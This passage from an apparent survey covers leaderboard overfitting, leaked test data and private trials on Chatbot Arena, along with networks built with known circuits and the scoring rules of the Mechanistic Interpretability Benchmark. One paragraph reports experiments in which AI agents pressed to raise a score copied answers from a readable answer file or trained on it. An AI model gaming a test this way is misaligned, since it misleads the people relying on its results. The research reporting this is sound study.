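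As a simpler defence, many contests keep a second hidden set and score it only once, at the end. Kaggle shows entrants a public score during a contest and ranks them on a private set afterwards. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017), which describes another attack on the scores, recommends ranking entrants only on examples that never contributed to a reported score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that one team in a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson had been adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and that it dropped from first place to eighth on the private set.

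But the final set has to be large enough. A small one removes the bias from repeated submissions but can leave the winner largely to chance. *MS MARCO* (2021), a study of a search engine leaderboard, compared rankings on 5,793 public queries with rankings on 45 private ones. The leader's rank was much less certain on the private queries.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

In theory, the best-known benchmarks should have become unreliable long ago, because thousands of researchers tuned their methods on the same few test sets. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) checked this by closely following the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet, the photograph collection behind the vision contest. The 10,000 new pictures came from the same website and roughly the same years, and crowd workers received similar instructions.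 The paper compared results on the new set with results on ImageNet's validation set, which had been reused more than the contest's secret test because most researchers had used it for development.

Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 83% to 72% when only its first guess counted. When any of five guesses could count, it fell from 96% to 90%, which wiped out about five years of progress. But the ranking barely changed. Of the models on the original list, the leader came third on the new test, the fourth came first, and AlexNet was 64th on both. A straight line fits the results well:

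new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 70% on the old test would get about 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would get about 68.6%, so a 10-point lead grows to about 11 points. If later models had improved by overfitting to the old test, their leads should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. Accuracy there fell by 3 to 15 points, but each additional point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 additional points on the new one.

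Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were harder. To test this, they built three versions of the new test that differed in how often crowd workers had agreed that a picture matched its label. Average accuracy varied by 14 points between the versions, and on the pictures with the most agreement the models did 2 points better than on the original test. This is convincing evidence that small choices in building a test can move scores a lot, but it doesn't quite rule out overfitting. As they acknowledge, the ranking and the slope would look the same if reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount.

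Kaggle offers a cleaner comparison because most of its contests split one dataset at random into public and private parts. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap was usually within 2 points and favoured the private score about as often as the public one. The top tenth of submissions showed more signs of overfitting, but the effect was typically under 1 point, even in contests with tens of thousands of submissions.

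Five of the 34 contests had larger gaps. In one, the organisers confirmed that the public and private parts were not a proper random split. Three others had very small sets. One of these had 90 public examples, and the other two had 100 and 209 private examples. The fifth contest had about 4,000 examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting.

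They also question whether limiting how often people can use a test is worthwhile. Their data can't settle this, because Kaggle already limited how often entrants could submit. Blum and Hardt suggest another reason overfitting is rare: researchers may imitate the Ladder without meaning to. Someone who uses the test only to check whether a new method clearly beats the old one learns very little about the individual answers.

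AI agents may be less restrained than human contestants. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) tested agents that build machine learning models. The agents had access to validation data and were told to maximise their validation score whatever it took. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was over 10% better than the result on data the agents had not seen. In an experiment in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), users kept pressing agents to raise a public score, and the agents could read a file containing the answers. Agents exploited the file in 403 runs, mostly by copying the answers or training on them. Stronger models did this more, though telling them not to use the answers mostly stopped it. Findings from the human contests of the 2010s may therefore not hold for contests that agents enter.

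### Extra accounts, leaked answers and private trials

The best-known breach of ImageNet's rules was an attempt to get more results from the hidden test than the rules allowed. According to the organisers' statement (ImageNet, 2015), a team from the Chinese company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 2014 and May 2015. The limit of two a week would have allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 in one five-day period.

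The team had reported an error rate of 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft (AIwire, 2015). The secret test had 100,000 images, so the standard error at this error rate was about 0.07 points. The luckiest of 200 equally good, independent entries would look about 0.18 points better than it was, which is most of the team's lead over Google. Luck probably helped less than this, since similar versions of one system make similar mistakes. But the organisers pointed out that the team could also have used the scores to decide what to work on next, which this calculation leaves out. They said the results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked Baidu not to enter for 12 months. The team leader, Ren Wu, apologised for what he called a mistake.

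Submission limits don't protect a hidden test if entrants can get the answers elsewhere. In a $10,000 Kaggle contest about pet adoption, the winning team took test data from the adoption website and hid this. Kaggle later disqualified the team, according to Slashdot's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*. Language models can gain the same advantage by accident if their training text includes the test questions. Researchers call this contamination. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends private test sets, regular new questions and published cut-off dates for training data.

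A leaderboard can be misleading even when it has no fixed test to leak. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The site scores the models from these votes using the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many versions of a model there in private and could publish only the best. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also competes on the Arena.

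To see how much luck could contribute, they entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Their simulation of the advantage from private testing is less helpful, because one passage gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions and another gives about 50 points for 20.

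LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It argues that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ, and that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. By LMArena's own analysis, the benefit is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades as new visitors vote. LMArena said any company could test several versions. It also promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

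A rough calculation supports a figure closer to the operators'. The identical copies' scores had margins of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10 if these are 95% intervals. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would then score about 20 points too high when the company chose it. New votes would gradually remove that error, but not a real difference in how much visitors like each version. The operators think the leaderboard is working as intended when it helps companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that companies are tailoring models to the Arena's voters instead of improving them generally. Simon Willison, a software developer, found an earlier reply from the Arena disappointing because it did not address the incentive to test dozens of versions and hide the failures.

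### What carries over to interpretability

Interpretability contests draw far fewer entries than Kaggle's, which limits overfitting to the hidden test, but their hidden sets can be so small that even a few entries make the top score misleading. The 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), for instance, has a hidden set of just 50 questions. At that size, the top scorer among 10 equally good methods would look about 11 points better than it is. The reassuring findings about ImageNet and Kaggle come from tests with thousands of examples, and a 50-question set is more like the Kaggle contests that Roelofs and colleagues set aside as outliers. The mathematical guarantees of the Ladder and Thresholdout are also too weak to help with so few examples.

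Organisers can easily enlarge the hidden set for a claim about one model's behaviour by writing thousands of new sentences after entries close. If the model is public, entrants can also check their own work on new sentences, so they have less reason to probe the leaderboard.

Running more sentences through each network adds little evidence that a method finds the right explanation in networks generally. The relevant sample size is the number of networks, or of planted circuits and behaviours. Similarly, the thousands of brain recordings in the Kaggle contest came from only seven people. If organisers hide 10 networks and mark each answer right or wrong, a method that is right half the time has a standard error of 16 points, regardless of how many sentences they run through each network. If two methods differ by 10 points and make their mistakes independently, the organisers would need about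 200 networks for that difference to be twice its standard error. They would need fewer if the methods tended to fail on the same networks, because comparing the methods network by network would then be more precise.

Public models also make contamination harder to prevent. Researchers have published circuits for GPT-2's best-studied tasks, so an entrant can look up the expected answer, and an AI agent may have been trained on it. Keeping the test sentences secret doesn't help, because the explanation is already public. Organisers can avoid the problem by training new networks for the final scoring and keeping the intended mechanism private.

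Extra accounts would help a cheat in interpretability at least as much as they helped Baidu's team, since each score on a small test reveals more about each answer. Private trials are harder to police because submission limits don't apply to them. An analyst can try thousands of combinations of settings on a public model and submit only the best circuit. This does little harm if the organisers score the circuit once on new inputs, where a lucky fit will tend to disappear. But if all of a leaderboard's inputs are public, nobody can tell whether a top score reflects a better method or a longer search.

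## Networks built with a known circuit inside

Organisers who want to score explanations of new, private networks need a reliable way to build mechanisms into them. They can write the weights directly from a program, or train a network while controlling what each of its parts does.

### Compiling a program into weights

Most of this work uses transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word or symbol in its input, and each layer reads these numbers and adds to them. Attention heads carry information from one position in the input to another, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on each position separately.

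*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to parts of a transformer. Instructions that deal with each symbol on its own, such as checking whether it is an "x", become MLPs, while those that combine information from several positions, such as taking an average, become attention heads.

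One example program computes, at each position, what fraction of the symbols so far are "x". For the input "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr compiles it in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the program's operations. Here the program checks each symbol for "x" and then averages the results.
2. It lists every value that each operation could produce. This is possible because the symbols and the maximum input length are fixed in advance.
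3. It translates each operation into an MLP or an attention head, using hand-designed templates.
4. It assigns these parts to layers, so that each operation comes after the ones it depends on.
5. It reserves separate places in the running lists for each variable and stacks the parts into a network.
6. It writes out the weights.

The finished network keeps 14 numbers per position. Twelve describe the input, one records whether the symbol is an "x", and one holds the fraction. The program is the correct explanation of the network.

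Compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they have no superposition because each variable has its own dimensions. A method could therefore find much of the circuit by looking for nonzero values. Lindner and colleagues tried compressing the variables into fewer dimensions, but parts that were entirely zero stayed zero.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

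Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench to get known circuits with more natural weights. It has 86 small transformers, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. For each program, the researchers chose which components of a new network would perform the function of each part of the compiled network, and then trained the new network. It had spare attention heads, and the components without an assigned function were supposed to do nothing.

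Their training method relies on patching, also called an interchange intervention. Write Swap(M, b, s, V) for the output of network M on a base input, b, when component V has its activation from a source input, s. For each pair of inputs, strict interchange intervention training adjusts the new network three times:

1. Pick a variable V in the known circuit and make the same swap in both networks. Adjust the new network to reduce the difference between Swap(known, b, s, V) and Swap(new, b, s, V′), where V′ is the component assigned to V.
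2. Pick a component U outside the circuit and swap its activation in the new network. Adjust the network to reduce the difference between Swap(new, b, s, U) and the correct answer for b, since this swap should change nothing.
3. Run the new network on b without any swap and reduce the difference between its output and the correct answer.

An earlier version of the method lacked step 2. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2 by adding the outputs of three components, A, B and C, and only A belongs to the circuit. Training might produce A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = −x. The total is always right because B and C cancel. Swapping A's activation from x = 4 into a run on x = 1 gives 14, as the known circuit predicts, so steps 1 and 3 detect no problem. But swapping B's activation instead gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, when the answer should still be 5. Step 2 penalises that error until B and C no longer vary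 with x.

Gupta and colleagues tested 16 of the networks in detail. Swapping a component outside the circuit changed the output at most 9% of the time, and in most networks almost never. But in one network, setting the median component outside the circuit to zero changed 75% of the answers. Step 2 allows this because a component outside the circuit can still add a constant amount to the output, and zeroing it removes the constant.

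The planted circuits also did surprisingly badly alone. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation, accuracy ranged from 0% to 100% and exceeded 90% in only seven of the 16 networks. The 0% score is partly due to strict marking, because that network outputs a fraction and its accuracy rises to 84% if errors of up to 0.25 count as correct. A contest that scored circuits by this kind of faithfulness would still mark down the correct circuit in more than half of the networks. One likely reason for the low accuracy is that step 2 tested the outside components one at a time, so several could still matter together. For the 69 networks added later, the team swapped a random selection of these components at once.

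### Scoring a circuit against the answer

When the circuit is known, a scorer can count the connections an entrant identifies correctly. Precision is the share of the entrant's chosen connections that belong to the circuit, and recall is the share of the circuit's connections that the entrant chose. Most methods rank all the connections by importance without setting a cut-off, so both scores depend on how many connections the scorer keeps. For example, if a network has eight connections, three of them in the circuit, and a method ranks those three 1st, 2nd and 4th, then keeping the top two gives 100% precision and 67% recall, while keeping the top four gives 75% precision and 100% recall.

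| Connections kept | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 2 | 100% | 67% |
| Top 3 | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Top 4 | 3 | 75% | 100% |
| All 8 | 3 | 38% | 100% |

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it. There are 3 × 5 = 15 such pairs here, and the method orders 14 of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.93. Random ranking would average 0.5.

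When the circuit is a small part of the network, a method can have a high AUROC and still miss the circuit. Suppose 10 of 1,000 connections belong to the circuit and a method ranks them 51st to 60th. Each of the 10 ranks above 940 of the 990 connections outside the circuit, so the AUROC is 0.95. Yet an entrant who kept the top 50 connections would have none of the circuit. Organisers should therefore report precision as well.

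Gupta and colleagues compared five methods by AUROC. The slowest, ACDC, tests connections by removing them one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output enough. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates every connection's effect at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. A randomly picked ACDC score beat a randomly picked EAP score 91% of the time, but a refinement of EAP that averages gradients over several points did about as well as ACDC. ACDC also clearly beat subnetwork probing, which trains a mask to switch off unneeded components, although an earlier comparison on circuits that researchers had found by hand showed no clear difference between the two. ACDC's lead over a version of subnetwork probing that masks connections is less certain, because the p-value was 0.028 and the study made ten pairwise comparisons.

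InterpBench cannot serve as a hidden test, because its networks are published with their answers. But organisers could use the same recipe to make private networks, and training usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor. When Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied the recipe to 30 more programs in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, only eight of the resulting networks passed their check. At that rate, producing the 200 networks needed to separate two methods in the earlier example would take about 750 attempts. The programs would also have to differ enough to count as separate tests. InterpBench includes three similar networks, which respectively double, triple and square every number in a list.

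Tan and colleagues wanted more networks with known circuits because they were using the circuits as training data. Their program learned from 25 networks and then ranked the connections of 16 others, with a median AUROC of 0.946. It did about as well as methods that analyse each network from scratch, but it could have learned patterns produced by InterpBench's training process that ordinary networks don't share. The researchers limit their conclusions to networks of this kind.

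### Planted features for sparse autoencoders

InterpBench's networks do too little to test sparse autoencoders, which are meant to pull apart thousands of overlapping features. Researchers have instead generated artificial activations from features they chose themselves, without training a language model at all. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, compute each list of activations as

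a = Σ_i c_i d_i + b

where d_i is the direction of planted feature i, c_i is its strength (usually zero), and b is a constant. Their standard set has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features are much more common than others, and many form trees, in the way that "golden retriever" can apply only where "dog" does.

An SAE sees the activations but not the features. The scorer then matches each dictionary entry to a planted feature and checks whether the two switch on together, using

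F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision here is how often the feature was present when an entry activated, and recall is how often the entry activated when the feature was present. The best design, a Matryoshka SAE, scored about 0.88. Simple probes trained with the right answers averaged 0.974, so the activations did contain the information needed to find the features. Another design, matching pursuit, reconstructed the activations best but was poor at finding features. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, the features it learned got worse even though its reconstructions improved.

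In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The features varied in frequency but were not arranged in trees. All four sparse autoencoder designs tested reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, a close relative, recovered three of the 3,200.

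Both studies show that an SAE can reconstruct its input well without finding the right features, but they disagree about which design is best. The Matryoshka design led in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test, but Korznikov and colleagues found it no better than two of the designs it had beaten in that test. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso let the features' strengths vary more, an older, standard SAE matched the planted directions best. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that such a test shows recovery only for data generated in the chosen way. Nobody knows which settings would match a real language model.

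This leaves room for researchers to choose settings that suit their own method. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a training technique and tests it on the Linear Representation Bench, which its creators designed to satisfy their theory's assumptions exactly. The technique improved recovery there, as expected. A shared standard set is harder to tailor to one method, and other researchers have started to use the one from SynthSAEBench, as in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026).

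### Puzzles whose answer key was not enough

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, posted two networks and challenged readers to explain them. Casper thought interpretability researchers too often picked models and tasks that suited their methods, and he wanted to give them problems they had not chosen. Entrants had to find the rule that generated the training labels and the mechanism each network used. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both challenges, and Casper and another researcher, Neel Nanda, donated $1,500 in prize money to a group the winners chose.

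One network labeled pictures of handwritten digits by a secret rule. A picture got the label 1 if its difference from a particular image was small or large, and 0 if the difference was medium. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network had developed detectors for that image and for its opposite, which explained the rule neatly. But Casper had published the image as a hint, and someone else found the rule by playing with the network, without using interpretability methods.

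The other network was a one-layer transformer trained to give pairs of numbers one of two labels. The rule for the correct labels was a deliberately odd mixture of squares, square roots and remainders. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network worked but did not recover the rule. They argued that nobody could feasibly recover it, because the network had never learned it. Casper wrote in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that the network seemed to label each pair by its similarity to nearby pairs. He accepted the solution "with an asterisk", although it did not include the rule he had asked for. He noted that it left some things unexplained, such as why the network's mistakes clustered near curved boundaries between the two labels.

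An automatic scorer that checked only the rule would have given full marks to the person who did no interpretability and none to the team that explained the transformer. Casper knew what he had trained the networks to do, but not how they did it, so a judge had to assess the team's explanation. InterpBench's training method is meant to produce networks whose circuits are already known.

The Bau Lab, a university research group, began publishing similar monthly puzzles in 2026. Entrants get a small trained network and a starter notebook, and try to work out the network's algorithm. The April puzzle, *Max of List* (2026), had two networks that pick the largest number in a list. The harder one received two-digit numbers as separate digits and had to combine them. The May network counted the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten. A participant's analysis, Enouen's *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*,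 gives its size as 9,600 parameters, small enough for one person to study closely. The lab then announced a break until September on its *Mech Interp Puzzles* page.

These puzzles are good practice, but they would be awkward to score automatically for the same reason as Casper's. A network could count distinct symbols by checking which of the ten possible symbols are present, or by counting the positions where a symbol appears for the first time. Both methods always give the right total, so knowing the task doesn't reveal which one the network learned.

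### Do results carry over to ordinary networks?

Furman's objection, that forcing a network to follow a chosen algorithm may make it unlike ordinary ones, applies to everything above except the puzzles. Gupta and colleagues tested it by training ordinary networks on the same tasks. They ran ACDC on each network, ablated the parts ACDC rejected at various thresholds, and recorded the accuracy. The accuracies of InterpBench-style networks correlated at 0.80 with those of ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for Tracr's. The InterpBench-style networks also had a much more natural distribution of weights than Tracr's. Networks trained without the strict second step had a slightly higher correlation of 0.86, but the researchers consider that difference too small to interpret.

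But those ordinary networks were tiny and did only one task each, and GPT-2 small looks quite different. On the task of choosing between two names, swapping a component in the published circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, and swapping one outside it changed the answer 0.9% of the time. Some outside components mattered more than some inside ones. In InterpBench's network for a simplified version of the task, the figures were at least 48% inside the circuit and at most 0.1% outside. GPT-2 may use many components that can replace one another, which would fit Chen and colleagues' finding that removing any one of three important connections had almost no effect. A method that finds the circuit in InterpBench's network could therefore easily fail on GPT-2, where components inside and outside the circuit differ much less in their effects.

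Evidence from planted behaviours supports the same conclusion. For *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) trained unusual behaviours into 61 small language models using seven techniques. How easily interpretability methods found a behaviour depended strongly on the training technique, and the more realistic techniques often made it harder to find.

There is better evidence that failures found in networks with planted features or circuits also occur in real models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used planted features to check common SAE scores. One score, which measures how well an SAE can remove a misleading association, such as that between being a doctor and being male, ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. On a real language model, Gemma 2, the same score fell during training for two of four SAEs,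 which independently suggests that the score is flawed. Similarly, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that faithfulness can favour the worse of two equally large circuits, both in InterpBench's networks and in ordinary language models. SynthSAEBench also reproduces several patterns from real models, including the Matryoshka design's combination of good features and poor copies, but researchers already knew about those patterns when they built it.

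The InterpBench and SynthSAEBench papers both present their benchmarks as minimum tests: a method that fails under such favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a large language model. This is mostly persuasive, but EAP's poor result shows that a built network can also be unfair to a method. EAP depends on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until the swaps worked perfectly. An organiser who dropped EAP because of this result might be rejecting it for a quirk of how these networks were trained.

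Organisers can guard against such quirks by building networks in several ways and trusting a ranking only if it holds across them. They also need to include ordinary models, even though these have no known circuit to check answers against. MIB includes one InterpBench network alongside ordinary language models.

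## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark and its shared task

MIB comes closer than InterpBench to the arrangement used in speech and vision, because it has a public leaderboard and private test questions as well as common data and automatic scores. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built MIB to test whether new interpretability methods improve on older ones. It has two tracks. In the circuit track, entrants identify the components and connections that a model uses for a task. In the causal variable track, they identify where the model's activations hold a particular piece of information, such as the digit carried in a sum.

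### Tasks, models and test sets

Both tracks use four tasks. The first is indirect object identification, the choice between "Mary" and "John" that researchers have studied so often in GPT-2. The second is adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits. The third is a set of multiple-choice questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?", where the prompt contains the answer and the model only has to pick the right letter. The fourth is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a collection of school science questions in an easy and a hard set. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, give the number of examples in each:

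| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between names | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Multiple choice | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge, easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge, hard | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |

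Entrants develop a method on the first three sets, and only the organisers can see the fourth. The private sentences for the name task use names and objects that don't appear in the public data, so a circuit that works only for particular names should lose points. The causal variable track also includes RAVEL, a set of questions about cities, such as which continent Paris is on.

The models are GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The circuit track adds one InterpBench network with a planted circuit. The organisers include a language model on a task only if it gets at least 75% of the answers right. This leaves 11 model-task pairs in the circuit track, counting addition and subtraction as one task.

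Each example comes with a counterfactual input, a second prompt with a different correct answer. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", it could be the same sentence with Mary as the giver, which changes the answer from "Mary" to "John". To test a circuit, the scorer runs the model on the first prompt but replaces the activation of every component outside the circuit with that component's activation on the second. If the circuit does the task by itself, the model should still answer "Mary". The organisers fix these pairs in advance, so entrants cannot choose easier ones.

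Entrants in the circuit track upload circuits, not the program that found them. They can send an importance score for every component or connection, and the organisers then keep the highest-ranked ones. Alternatively, they can send nine circuits containing at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the model's connections, respectively. A whole component counts as all its outgoing connections, and half of its neurons count as half of those connections.

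### Two scores for a circuit

The scorer first calculates the faithfulness of each of the nine circuits:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the counterfactual one, where logits are the raw scores a model gives to possible next words. C is the circuit, N is the full model, and ∅ is an empty circuit, where every component has its counterfactual activation. Faithfulness is therefore 0 for the empty circuit and 1 for the full model.

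Suppose the full model prefers "Mary" by 3 points, and the empty circuit prefers "John" by 3, so that m(∅) is −3. A circuit that prefers "Mary" by 3 points has a faithfulness of (3 + 3)/6 = 1, and one that prefers "Mary" by 9 points has a faithfulness of (9 + 3)/6 = 2. A circuit can score above 1 because some components of the full model push against the right answer. If the circuit leaves these out, they receive activations from the other sentence and may push against "John" instead.

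Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers used "faithfulness" for two different aims, finding the parts that make a model good at a task and finding the parts that reproduce its behaviour, mistakes included. They therefore defined two scores. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1:

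CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

where k is the share of the model's connections in the circuit, from 0 to 1. The organisers approximate both areas by adding up strips between the sizes they test. A high CPR is good, and so is a CMD close to 0.

Suppose one method finds circuits that match the full model at all nine sizes, so f is always 1. A second finds circuits with a faithfulness of 2 at all nine sizes, and a third finds circuits that do nothing. All three curves reach 1 at the right-hand end, because a circuit with 100% of the connections is the full model. For the second method, the first half of the curve adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the CPR, and the second half, where the curve falls from 2 to 1, adds 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

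| Circuits up to 50% of the model | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Match the full model (f = 1) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Double its preference (f = 2) | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Do nothing (f = 0) | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The second method wins easily on CPR, but its CMD of 0.75 is no better than that of circuits that do nothing, and is the same as the published CMD for a random ranking of GPT-2's connections on the name task. CMD is the more sensible score for someone who wants to explain the model, because a circuit that behaves very differently from the model is a poor account of it.

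Published CPR values can be much higher than the one in this example. For Gemma-2 on the name task, one method from the original benchmark has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. To reach that CPR, its circuits would need a faithfulness of about 3.9 at every size up to 50%. One set of circuits could not produce both scores, because a curve that averages 3.20 must be at least 2.20 away from 1 on average. The likely explanation is that the method gives positive scores to connections that help the right answer and negative scores to those that hurt it. Keeping the connections with the most positive scores produces a circuit that exaggerates the model's preference, while keeping those with the largest scores of either sign produces one that copies it.

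Neither score depends much on small circuits. Circuit sizes from 0.1% to 2% take up less than 2% of the horizontal axis. If a method's circuits did nothing at 2% or below and matched the model perfectly from 5% upwards, its CMD would be about 0.03, as good as most of the leading scores for GPT-2. But 5% of GPT-2 small is more than 1,500 connections, far too many for a person to follow one by one. A method can therefore get a nearly perfect CMD without finding any circuit small enough to understand.

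### Scoring a causal variable

The causal variable track starts from a proposed account of how a model solves a task. For addition, this could be the method children learn: add the ones, carry if necessary, then add the tens. The carried digit is a variable in this account, and an entrant tries to show where the model represents it.

An entrant uploads a featurizer, which rewrites a list of activations as a new list of features, and an inverse that turns the features back into activations. The entrant also states which features hold the variable. Suppose the base input is 13 + 25, which has no carry, and the counterfactual is 17 + 46, which does. The scorer then works as follows:

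1. It runs the model on 17 + 46, applies the featurizer and records the chosen features.
2. It runs the model on 13 + 25, applies the featurizer at the same place and swaps in the recorded features.
3. It converts the result back into activations and lets the model finish.
4. It counts a success if the model answers 48.

The correct answers to the two sums are 38 and 63. If the model had carried a 1 while adding 13 and 25, it would have got 48, and a model is unlikely to produce that number unless the swap changed only the carry. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, which the organisers report both as an average over the model's layers and for the best layer.

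A low score is hard to interpret. Even at the best layer, the best method in the original benchmark moved the carried digit in 44% of cases for Gemma-2 and 65% for Llama-3.1. The methods may have missed the carry, or the models may not add by carrying.

### What the first results showed

Several of the best methods in the circuit track were based on edge attribution patching (EAP), which had done badly on InterpBench's networks. They use integrated gradients, which average gradients over several points. UGS, which trains a mask over the connections, also did well. Ranking single connections generally worked better than ranking whole components, probably in part because choosing a component counts all its outgoing connections toward the limit on connections.

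Mueller and colleagues also found that methods did better when they searched for circuits using counterfactual activations rather than other replacements. On GPT-2's name task, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 with counterfactual activations and 0.29 with average ones. But the scorer also uses counterfactual activations, so these methods were searching with the same kind of replacement used to score them.

The ranking was different on the one network with a known circuit, where the benchmark scores methods by AUROC. EAP with average activations scored 0.78, and the integrated gradients version behind the 3.20 scored 0.71, although it was far better at copying the language models. A second integrated gradients version scored 0.81, the highest of the methods that Arad and colleagues list, so the two kinds of score don't always conflict. It is hard to say more from a single network.

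In the other track, distributed alignment search (DAS) performed best. It uses examples of successful swaps to learn a rotation of the activations that gathers the variable into a few directions. Other methods start from a given set of features and learn only a mask, which selects the ones to swap. The features can be raw neurons, SAE dictionary entries, or principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. As the simplest comparison, the researchers swapped the whole list of activations. For three variables from Arad and colleagues, the table gives the percentage of successful swaps averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

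| Method | City's continent (Gemma-2) | Carried digit (Llama-3.1) | Position of the right answer (Gemma-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 54 (65) | 77 (93) |
| Mask over neurons | 66 (71) | 47 (58) | 63 (84) |
| Mask over principal components | 63 (70) | 37 (56) | 52 (81) |
| Mask over SAE features | 64 (72) | 38 (55) | 51 (65) |
| All activations | 48 (62) | 35 (45) | 44 (77) |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features were no better than neurons except on the continent variable in Gemma-2, where the features led by one point in the best layer. In all 12 combinations of model and variable where both have scores, SAE features scored lower on average, by 1 to 12 points. In the best layer, they led in three combinations, by one point each, and trailed in nine, by up to 19 points. Their scores also varied widely. For one variable in Llama-3.1 they came within a point of perfect,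 but for the position of the right answer in Gemma-2 they did worse in the best layer than swapping everything.

DAS had an advantage because researchers train it on the same kind of swap that the scorer uses. The comparison between SAE features and neurons is fairer, since both get the same mask training. Researchers had hoped that an SAE would divide a network into more meaningful parts than its neurons, but for these variables it didn't. Another reason to use SAEs is to discover concepts that nobody thought to look for, and this track doesn't test that because the researchers named every variable in advance.

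### The BlackboxNLP shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the inner workings of language models, ran a contest based on MIB in 2025. According to BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), the organisers announced it on 14 May and accepted results until 1 August. Entrants could make two submissions a week, or about 22 in total, and could choose to cover only some of the models and tasks.

Four teams entered ten methods. Three teams chose the circuit track:

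- Mondorf's team combined existing methods. One version averaged the scores from three forms of EAP. Another used EAP's scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns which connections to remove. A hybrid averaged all four sets of scores.
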